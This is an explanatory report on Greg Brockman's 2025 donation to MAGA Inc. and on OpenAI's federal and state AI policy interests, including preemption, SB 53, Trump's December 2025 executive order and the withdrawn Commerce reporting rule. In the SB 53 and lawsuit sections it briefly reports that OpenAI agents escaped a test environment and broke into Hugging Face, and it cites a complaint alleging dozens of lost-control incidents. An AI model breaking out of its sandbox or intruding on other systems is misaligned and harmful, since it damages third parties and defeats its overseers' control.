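# OpenAI's interests in federal policy and Greg Brockman's 2025 donation to MAGA Inc.

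## The donation and what OpenAI wanted from Washington

Greg Brockman is the president and a co-founder of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. On September 12, 2025, Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting President Donald Trump. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. The couple gave the money as private individuals, but OpenAI had spent much of that year asking the Trump administration for protection from state AI laws, help with data centers, quicker access to government contracts, a favorable position on copyright, and export rules that would let it sell more widely. No public evidence shows that anyone traded the gift for a decision on any of these requests. The gift's significance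 depends on which of them the administration could deliver and how much it had delivered before the donation.

### The gift in the filing

MAGA Inc. disclosed the gift in a report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that administers campaign finance law, covering July 1 to December 22, 2025. Other super PACs had until January 31, 2026 to name their donors for the second half of the year. MAGA Inc. reported sooner because it had taken part in a special election that December, according to NBC News's *New megadonors with major business before the government back Trump's super PAC*. The gift became news in the first days of January, about sixteen weeks after the September 12 donation. That date comes from Briefly's *OpenAI exec becomes top Trump donor with $25 million gift*, a digest of press coverage that relies on the filing.

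MAGA Inc. raised $102 million in the period, according to Bloomberg's *Schwarzman, OpenAI's Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026). The Brockmans gave $25 million of that, about 24.5% of the total, or "nearly $1 out of every $4" (Schouten, 2026, *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*). Their gift was a little under 9% of the more than $289 million the committee raised in all of 2025, according to the total in NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*.

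Accounts differ on how much each spouse gave. Bloomberg and Schouten credited all $25 million to Greg Brockman. NBC News, working from FEC records, found $12.5 million from him and a gift from Anna Brockman that "appears" to match it on the same day. Lubin's *Trump's biggest donors in 2025 were AI CEOs, a TikTok board member* gave the same figures without qualification. Lake's August 2026 Fortune article, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman gave $5.5 million to protect the home*, said they had each given $25 million, citing the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University.

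That looks like a misreading, and the correct figure is $12.5 million each. The Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026) reports that the couple "together" gave $25 million. Lake also puts the couple's total giving at roughly $75 million, of which $50 million went to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs candidates who favor light AI regulation. That leaves $25 million for MAGA Inc. In July 2026, The Badger Project's *Hendricks gave $25M to MAGA Inc., her largest recorded political donation ever* (2026) described two later gifts of $25 million, from Diane Hendricks and Miriam Adelson, as tied for the committee's largest individual donation ever, which could not be right if either Brockman had given that much alone.

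Before this donation, Greg Brockman's largest federal contributions were $2,700 each, including one to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in 2016 and one to the Republican congressman Patrick McHenry in 2018. That was then the most a person could legally give a candidate per election, so part of the increase reflects his giving to a super PAC instead of a candidate. But he could also have given larger sums to super PACs in those years. In a post on X at the end of 2025, he said the couple's new political giving was meant to support policies that advance American innovation.

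### Why donors fund a president who cannot run again

Federal law caps contributions to candidates, but super PACs can accept unlimited contributions because of an appeals court ruling that built on Supreme Court precedent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Campaign Finance Law* explains. The courts reasoned that a group spending independently of a candidate does not corrupt that candidate, so the government has no good reason to limit contributions to the group. The FEC's *Federal government contractors (2024)* defines an independent expenditure as spending on a message that expressly urges the election or defeat of an identified candidate, made without cooperating or consulting with any candidate or party on the message.

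MAGA Inc. is an odd fit for this scheme because the politician it supports already holds office and the Constitution bars him from another term. The Brennan Center found that it still raised $305 million between the 2024 election and early February 2026, five times the previous record for super PAC support of a president in the year after an election. Groups backing Joe Biden raised $57 million after his win, when most people expected him to run again. Donors of $1 million or more gave 96% of MAGA Inc.'s total.

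NOTUS suggests that the money could help Republicans in the November 2026 midterm elections or endear the giver to Trump, and both explanations can be true of the same donor. MAGA Inc.'s accounts give the electoral explanation only modest support. The committee started 2026 with $304.4 million, took in $111.6 million more by July 31 and spent $12.5 million, according to its July report to the FEC (MAGA Inc., 2026). In the first seven months of an election year, it spent half of what the Brockmans had given it. Super PACs tend to spend late, and a large reserve can influence candidates before it is spent, so the low figure does not rule out an electoral purpose. But it does mean that a donor in September 2025 was giving to a fund with no published spending plan.

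Schouten said the donors included people and companies "with interests before the government." NBC News reported the same pattern but cautioned that it is an old one. A nonprofit supporting Biden's agenda raised almost $41 million in 2021, while his administration was writing major legislation, and did not have to name its donors. Brockman's gift is public because MAGA Inc. must disclose who its donors are.

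### A personal gift and a company gift

A company that holds or is negotiating for a federal contract may not give to a super PAC, but its officers, employees and shareholders may give from their personal assets. The FEC applies the ban from the start of negotiations or the government's request for proposals, whichever comes first, until the work or the negotiations end. Taft's *Contractor Campaign Contributions Post-Citizens United* notes that the ban may not extend to a contractor's parent company, because the FEC regards a parent and its subsidiary as separate entities. Still, because OpenAI wanted federal work, a gift in its own name carried a legal risk that a gift from Brockman, its president, did not.

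OpenAI has maintained that position publicly. In February 2026, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told staff that the company would not fund political action committees, and told CNN that it wanted to keep control of its own political spending (Gold, *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*). That June, the company stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given to no super PAC, candidate or campaign, and that employees who donate "speak for themselves and not OpenAI". Coverage of the MAGA Inc. filing is consistent with this, since it names the Brockmans, not the company, as the donors.

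These statements establish that the money was Brockman's own, but not how the recipients understood the gift. Anyone at MAGA Inc. who looked him up would have found that he was the president of OpenAI, and nearly every news account identified him that way. A personal gift is weak evidence of what OpenAI decided as a company, but the source of the money has little bearing on whether it earned OpenAI any goodwill.

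### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's requests are unusually easy to establish because the company published them. On January 23, 2025, three days into his second term, Trump signed an executive order (a presidential instruction to federal agencies) calling for a national plan on AI. On February 6, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, or OSTP, invited public comment on the plan. It had received 10,068 submissions by the March 15 deadline. NITRD, the federal computing-research office that helped run the consultation, later posted them online.

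One came from OpenAI, whose fifteen-page submission Lehane (2025) signed on March 13, almost exactly six months before the Brockmans' gift. It presents nearly every proposal as a way to stay ahead of China, whose DeepSeek models had just drawn wide attention. Its five headings are preemption (federal law displacing state law), export controls, copyright, infrastructure and government adoption of AI. According to Mintz's *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan*, OSTP had asked for comments on data centers, chips and procurement, among other topics, so part of OpenAI's list covered subjects the government had raised.

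The requests, in brief:

- OpenAI wanted relief from the 781 AI bills it counted in state legislatures that year, including federal preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time.
- In place of those rules it proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government, through a single "front door" overseen by the Commerce Department, with liability protection for companies that joined.
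- For data centers it backed government guarantees, purchase commitments, tax credits and loans, along with faster permits and a national program to build power lines.
- It asked agencies to shorten security approvals that took 12 to 18 months, speed up clearances for AI companies and pay for custom models trained on classified data.
- On copyright, it urged the government to protect the training of AI models on copyrighted works as fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, and to weigh in on court cases where that principle was at risk.
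- It wanted to keep the three-tier system that sorted countries by their access to advanced American chips, but with many more countries in the top tier, no caps on computing power there, and China still shut out.

Lehane (2025) wrote to OSTP again on October 27, about six weeks after the gift and more than two months before the press reported it. Much of this second letter concerns electricity, but Lehane also asks OSTP to work with Congress to extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a federal tax credit for chip manufacturing, to AI data centers, AI servers and parts for the power grid. The March submission does not contain this specific request.

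The government responded to its consultation with the AI Action Plan, which the White House published on July 23, 2025, after the March submission and seven weeks before the Brockmans' donation. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Under each pillar, the text (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) sets out "recommended policy actions" and usually names an agency to lead them. DLA Piper's *White House unveils US AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that the plan is an executive-branch initiative and describes its contents as policy recommendations. Publishing it did not change any statute or appropriate money.

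The plan covers four of the five subjects in OpenAI's submission: state regulation, data centers, government use of AI and exports. It makes no recommendation on the fifth, copyright. The gift is a poor explanation for this overlap because it came after the plan, and there is no evidence that anyone had promised the money beforehand. OpenAI's submission doesn't fully explain the overlap either, because other companies made similar requests. Google's submission "largely echoed OpenAI's points," according to ETCentric's *OpenAI and Google Press for Relief on Copyright, State Laws* (2025), and Mintz found that several technology companies asked for federal preemption, fair use and quicker permits.

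### Five questions about each request

These requests differed in who had power over them and in how far along they were in September 2025. Treating them as a single request makes the gift look either more sinister or more innocent than the facts support. Five questions help distinguish them.

1. What had OpenAI asked for? The wording matters, because a policy that pleased the AI industry in general may still have fallen short of the company's own request, or gone well past it.

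2. Who could grant it: the president, an agency, Congress, the courts or the states? A gift to a super PAC that supports the president matters most where the president or his appointees decide. OpenAI knew the limits of that power. A footnote in its March submission concedes that preempting state laws "will require an act of Congress." Whether AI training counts as fair use was a question already before the courts.

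3. Where did the request stand when the Brockmans gave? Anything the administration had done by September 12, 2025 it did without their $25 million. The same goes for access. In March, Lehane was already telling reporters that the administration had been "incredibly accessible," as Fox Business reported in *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*.

4. What happened afterwards? A favorable decision after the gift is compatible with influence, but it is also what one would expect from an administration carrying on with a policy it had announced in July. An unfavorable decision tells more, since it marks a limit on whatever the money could do.

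5. Did companies whose leaders gave nothing get the same? If a new rule helped every AI developer alike, the gift explains little about it, whereas a contract or a loan for OpenAI alone would call for closer study. The comparison is seldom clean. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to a group campaigning for more AI regulation, and Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had publicly attacked the company the year before. If Anthropic fared worse than OpenAI in Washington, its policy views might account for that as well as anyone's donations.

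## Federal override of state AI laws

OpenAI listed federal preemption of state AI laws first among the requests it sent to the White House in March 2025. The Trump administration pursued preemption first through Congress, then through federal grants, and then through an executive order. By December 2026, these efforts had not produced a federal statute that displaced a state one, although Colorado had rewritten its main AI law while the Justice Department was challenging it in court.

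### The bargain OpenAI proposed

OpenAI presented preemption as a trade in which developers would voluntarily let the federal government examine their models, and the government would shield participants from state rules on frontier model security. Lehane told Bloomberg, in an interview that Insurance Journal republished, that part of the incentive should be that a cooperating developer didn't "have to go through the state stuff." He expected the state processes to be far inferior to a federal one.

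Under the submission that Lehane signed, the Commerce Department office in charge, perhaps a reworked version of the Biden-era US AI Safety Institute, would test models on secure federal premises, compare them with foreign ones and coordinate technical standards. Participating companies would get protection from liability, classified intelligence about threats, safeguards for any information they shared and an easier route to government contracts. Companies that stayed out would get none of this and would still have to obey state law, so they had some incentive to join even though participation was voluntary.

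Under the bargain, states would lose the power to regulate the security of participating companies' frontier models, and no binding federal rules would replace theirs. Meyer (2025) noted in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* that the administration had already gutted the AI Safety Institute through mass firings, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spent years asking for AI regulation.

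The request was also narrower than Lehane's count of 781 state bills implied. The specific protection he asked for would not have covered bills on deepfakes or biased hiring software. His one example of a measure to preempt was SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of large models liable under new testing standards. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it in 2024. But elsewhere in the submission, Lehane asked the government to guarantee that state legislation would not undermine America's lead in AI, which could cover almost anything.

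The lawyer Oliver Roberts made a fuller case for preemption in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). He argued that companies might face 50 sets of safety standards and reporting rules, and that California, home to several leading developers, could end up setting national policy. He also thought states were ill-equipped to regulate a technology tied to national security. These are good reasons for a single federal standard but weaker ones for OpenAI's version, which removed the state rules and made the federal process optional. Roberts did allow, however, that Congress might bar states from regulating frontier models without replacing their rules.

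### What state laws cost OpenAI

The state law that matters most to OpenAI is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, seventeen days after the Brockmans' gift, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Longterm Wiki, and places its heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI's revenue is well above that threshold.

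Those developers must publish a safety framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists the dangers the law covers: expert-level help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight; and models that escape their developer's control. Developers must review the framework every year and update it within 30 days of a material change, according to the National Law Review. They must also keep an anonymous channel for employees to report dangers and regularly send the state assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

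Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

A $1 million fine is a minor expense for a company of OpenAI's size. SB 53 affects it more by turning a company's own published promises into legal obligations. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires little of developers, who adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and have to be honest about it. In February 2026 his group accused OpenAI of failing to do even that when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. In September the group made a second accusation, reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini,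 2026), that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models. Both are the group's allegations, not findings by the state.

SB 53 requires less incident reporting than its deadlines suggest. Under the definition that Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) set out, most reportable incidents involve death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily.

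New York's RAISE Act, short for Responsible AI Safety and Education, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to AI Law Tracker. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated those down to $1 million and $3 million before she signed it that December. The revised act borrows California's $500 million revenue line and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident once they have determined that one occurred. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. (Leading the Future, the super PAC to which the Brockmans also gave, campaigned against the act's sponsor, Alex Bores.)

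OpenAI therefore faces two similar laws with different deadlines and regulators, a small version of the patchwork it complained about. Neither is a heavy burden on its present terms. The industry had secured some of that relief without federal help. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California legislators also weakened SB 53 after lobbying by technology companies. Federal preemption would add protection against future state laws, such as another SB 1047 or a dozen laws that each define an incident differently.

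### Two failures in Congress

In May 2025, congressional Republicans made the first attempt at an override by putting a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill. The ban went further than OpenAI's March request because it covered almost every kind of state AI rule and required nothing of developers in return. NYU Stern's *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew her support, arguing that Congress could not stop states from protecting their citizens until it had passed its own online safety and privacy laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to strike the ban.

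The AI Action Plan followed three weeks later and was milder. It advised agencies that award AI-related discretionary funds to consider a state's AI rules when choosing recipients, and to limit funding where those rules might make it less effective. It also accepted that states could pass prudent laws that did not unduly restrict innovation. Trump went further in his speech launching the plan, calling for a single federal standard in place of fifty state ones.

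In November, two months after the Brockmans' gift, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so it attracts proposals that might fail on their own. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, promised that his party would block the whole bill if preemption was added. Republican leaders left it out.

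By then the White House was working on an alternative. On November 19, the news site The Information reported that officials were preparing an executive order that would direct the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. California had the most at stake because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

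### The December 2025 order and its results

Under the Constitution's supremacy clause, federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Congress has to pass that law or give an agency the power to make binding rules on the subject. An executive order directs the president's subordinates, not state legislatures. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that opposes preemption, wrote four days after the signing that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws." Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces his objections through the following year.

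The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), repeatedly limits its instructions to what existing law allows and describes them as a stopgap until a national standard exists. In the meantime, it gives federal agencies several ways to put pressure on states.

#### Lawsuits

Trump's executive order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The legal grounds suggested in the order include unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal regulations. If a judge agreed, the state could no longer enforce its law, but the law would remain on the books. The interstate commerce argument has been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's standards for pork produced in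 other states.

On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado on the side of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI had sued earlier that month over a 2024 state law against "algorithmic discrimination" in areas such as hiring. According to PPC Land (2026), the federal government had never before directly joined litigation against a state AI law. The department relied mainly on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, not on preemption. It argued that by making developers guard against unequal outcomes, Colorado was forcing them to discriminate by race and sex (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law*, 2026). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted that the department's press statement did not mention the new task force.

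No court ruled on the argument. On May 14, twenty days after the department intervened, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements." The replacement is the closest the administration's campaign has come to a success, but it is hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed, because Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law once, in 2025, before any federal challenge.

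Courts have also refused to block state AI laws in two cases that xAI brought without the Justice Department. In September 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend a Minnesota ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images of real people. The judge mainly cited xAI's delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, so the decision settles little about the law itself. Another court declined to block a California law that requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that xAI's appeal is before the Ninth Circuit.

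#### The list of burdensome laws

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state laws. At a minimum, the evaluation had to name laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. The second category could include SB 53, which is largely a disclosure law, though the order singles out only Colorado's law.

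A list of this kind is an opinion that a state can ignore, and the department missed its March 11, 2026 deadline for producing one (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). A May newsletter from Jenner & Block (2026) reported that the evaluation had still not appeared, and Broadband Breakfast's late-November review of the year's federal moves doesn't mention such a list either.

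#### Conditions on money

Commerce was also to make states with laws on the list ineligible for "non-deployment" funds from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program, a federal fund for extending internet service. These funds are money left over for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies were to consider whether they could attach similar conditions to their own grants, such as requiring a state to promise not to enforce its AI law while it received the money.

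Such a promise would suspend a state law in practice, but a state could decline the grant and keep its law. The broadband penalty also depends on the Commerce Department's list of state laws it has formally identified as onerous. Without that list, the penalty cannot apply to any state.

#### Two regulatory agencies

The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Such a standard could have mattered a good deal to OpenAI because it might cover the same subjects as SB 53, provided the commission has the authority to adopt it. The commission's deadline runs from the publication of the Commerce list, which has not been published, so this part of the order is delayed too.

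The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had to explain when a state law that requires changes to an AI model's truthful outputs conflicts with the federal ban on deception. The theory is that a developer deceives users by altering an accurate answer to comply with a state's discrimination law. On July 1, 2026, more than three months late, the commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed statement. The proposed statement describes a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if finalized, the statement would only give the agency's interpretation of its statute, and courts could disagree.

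#### A request for legislation

Finally, Trump told two advisers, one of them the AI and crypto adviser, to draft a legislative recommendation for Congress. This was the only part of the order that could lead to the repeal or displacement of state laws in general, but it depended on Congress, which had already declined twice to override them. The advisers could not propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centers, or rules on states' own purchase and use of AI. The White House published its framework on March 20, 2026, and again called for a "minimally burdensome national standard."

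States were largely undeterred. By mid-June 2026, their legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, according to a Future of Privacy Forum count reported in The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026).

### The federal bills of 2026

In Congress, preemption proposals became steadily more favorable to the states. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft House bill that would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. In exchange, large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The ban was seven years shorter than the 2025 moratorium, covered less, and came with federal duties. It was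 closer to a real bargain than OpenAI's proposal because developers could not opt out.

The two representatives also sponsored the FRONTIER Act. Its preemption clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Transparency and incident reporting are the core of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so this wording could have given OpenAI much of what it wanted. The bill would preserve other state powers, including the power to apply general business laws, regulate companies that use AI but don't develop it, and protect minors.

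On November 19, after Democrats had won the House in the midterm elections, Trahan published a revised outline built on "floor preemption," in which federal law sets a minimum level of protection. It would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in force. OpenAI had wanted something closer to a ceiling, a federal rule that no state could exceed. A floor would still bring some uniformity among states with weaker laws, but California and New York could make theirs as strict as they liked.

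Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that the rewritten FRONTIER Act, which it treats as the leading House bill on the subject, would protect stronger state rules. Congress had not passed either version. With Democrats taking over the House in January 2027, OpenAI was further from getting what it had originally requested than when Lehane made the request.

### OpenAI turns to the states

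OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on August 21, 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to make the law stricter. It wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or testing, to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, and to demand stronger cybersecurity throughout development. It defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information, which roughly describes the Hugging Face attack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, described OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law.

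OpenAI's request for more regulation from California can be read as self-interested, a reading that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) put to the executive Darren Kimura in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. OpenAI had said that its new safeguards took substantial engineering work, used a meaningful amount of computing power and delayed its research. Kimura said that a large company can absorb such costs more easily than its smaller competitors. A legal duty would impose on others an expense that OpenAI was already bearing, and publicly asking for regulation also looks good after an embarrassing breach. These motives would not make the proposed rules bad, and the company may well have learned from the incident.

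Lehane has also tried to get large states to pass matching laws. If California, New York and a few other big states impose the same requirements, a developer can follow one set of rules nationwide without Congress acting. New York's adoption of California's revenue threshold is an example of this convergence. The approach addresses OpenAI's complaint about inconsistent state laws and is much easier politically than preemption. However, it does not give the company the liability protection it sought in 2025, and it depends on every large state continuing to agree, since any of them can add new duties at any time.

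It also would not help with the state actions that now threaten OpenAI most. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* recounts that the attorneys general of eight states sued the company on October 14, 2026, under their laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices. They allege that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit over the Hugging Face attack under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the competition law, the surrender of any profits from the alleged conduct, and court orders that would change how OpenAI works. According to the complaint, the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80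 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27.

These laws apply to any business, and the FRONTIER Act would expressly preserve such laws. The narrow preemption that Lehane requested in 2025, covering state regulations "that focus on frontier model security," would probably not have stopped these suits. His broader request for liability protection might have, depending on how Congress wrote it. So the only version of preemption that could realistically have passed was worth less to OpenAI than one would expect from the size of the fight over it.

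### Whether the gift helped produce the order

Trump signed the executive order 90 days after the Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., and the order pursued the first item on OpenAI's list. These two facts give some reason to suspect a connection.

The administration announced its preference for limiting state AI laws in July 2025, so Brockman's September donation cannot have caused it. Republicans in Congress had tried to block state AI laws in May. In July, the administration published a plan to use federal funding against burdensome ones, and Trump publicly called for a single standard. Dentons' *Executive Order Establishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* describes the December order as building on the July plan.

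The donation could still have affected how hard officials pursued preemption. The order was tougher than the plan. It added a litigation task force and turned a general suggestion about grants into a specific threat to broadband money. But other developments could also explain the change. In the months between the two, California had enacted SB 53 and the defense bill was running into resistance, and much of the industry besides OpenAI wanted preemption. No public evidence shows that the donation changed the order's timing or contents, but it can't be ruled out that it made officials a little more eager.

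The order only loosely matches OpenAI's request. It has no voluntary testing program or liability protection, and it emphasizes ideological bias in AI outputs, which OpenAI's preemption proposal did not mention. Any benefits go to every developer, including Anthropic, whose leaders were on poor terms with the administration. The most tangible favor, the Justice Department's help in court, went only to xAI, one of OpenAI's fiercest rivals. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Musk had spent more than $250 million supporting Trump and other Republicans in 2024.

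If the gift was going to help OpenAI on state laws, it was most likely to do so through Congress. Trump needed Republican votes for preemption, and members facing reelection might hope MAGA Inc. would spend its reserve to support them or fear it would spend against them. But the defense bill passed without preemption just over three months after the Brockmans gave, and by late 2026 Trahan was rewriting the leading House bill to protect the stronger state laws that OpenAI had once asked the federal government to override.

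## Federal rules for the most capable AI models

In March 2025, Lehane asked the White House for a voluntary federal review of frontier models. A mandatory alternative was already pending at the Commerce Department. It would have required OpenAI and its main competitors to report their largest training runs and safety test results, but the Trump administration dropped it before the end of the year. In 2026, after AI models became good enough at breaking into computer systems to alarm officials, the administration began restricting who could use particular models, often without published rules. By then, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of MAGA Inc.'s largest donors, so both episodes may help show whether his donation protected the company.

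### The Commerce Department's reporting rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, proposed the rule on September 11, 2024. President Biden had told the department to collect this information in an October 2023 executive order on AI. Under the text in the Federal Register (2024), two activities would have required a report. One was any training run using more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold that California later wrote into SB 53. The other was building or acquiring a large computing cluster, which BIS defined as machines linked by networking faster than 300 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. At 10^20 operations per second, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

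A company that had done either of these things, or planned to within six months, would have notified BIS by email every quarter. BIS would then have sent it questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to deal with any follow-up. The questions had to cover:

- the company's current and planned training of advanced models, and the physical and digital security around that work;
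- who owned and held the models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response;
- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security.

In the proposal, BIS wanted test results on several dangers, including help for non-state groups seeking biological weapons, a model's ability to copy itself, and the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities. Less than two years later, software vulnerabilities were the administration's main reason for intervening in model releases.

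BIS could not have used the rule to stop or delay a model. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the reports would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if all 15 had to file. It promised to keep their answers confidential. Bullock (2024), of the Institute for Law & AI, wrote in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that the rule was a dry procedural measure that required little more of developers than "an e-mail or two" every few months, but still considered it important. Developers had already promised to share some safety information, but they decided what to share and when. Under the rule, BIS would choose the questions, and a company that ignored them could face civil or criminal penalties.

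Business groups wanted less reporting. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) saw no adequate justification for quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) argued that BIS had underestimated the burden. The leading AI developers objected less strongly, and according to Bullock, none of those that commented opposed mandatory reporting itself. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, and for more time to answer questions.

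OpenAI's comment went a bit further than Anthropic's. It asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure and verify that safe, reliable and effective AI remained available. Those limits would have left BIS much less free to ask new questions as models changed. But the comment still accepted a compulsory system, whereas the partnership OpenAI proposed in March 2025 was to be "purely voluntary" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The administration that received the comment wanted the rule, while the one that received the proposal had revoked the order behind it, so each document may reflect what OpenAI thought it could get.

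### Whether the gift ended the rule

In September 2026 The Lever, an investigative news site, connected the end of this rule to the Brockmans' donation. Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026) relays the argument of Lever reporter Freddy Brewster, which The Lever summed up as "money in, regulations out." Brewster's timeline begins with the rule's proposal in September 2024 and then lists a series of gifts to MAGA Inc. In January 2025, Tools for Humanity, a company linked to Sam Altman, gave $5 million. OpenAI investors Ben Horowitz and Marc Andreessen gave a combined $9 million in March, and Elon Musk gave $5 million in June. The Brockmans gave $25 million in September. Less than three months later, the Commerce Department formally withdrew the rule from the federal regulatory agenda.

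The sequence is accurate but omits the decisive event. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, nearly eight months before the Brockmans donated. The proposed rule was meant to carry out that order, which had directed the commerce secretary to require these reports.

After the order was revoked, BIS could still have rewritten the rule's justification and legally finalized it. Its authority came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute that lets the president collect information from industry for national defense, and an older executive order had already delegated that power to the Commerce Department. The new administration showed little interest in doing so. Prominent Republicans had been attacking this use of the statute since the months after Biden signed his order. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future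 "by hand-wringing about safety," according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Bullock had expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule unless the next administration decided to scrap it.

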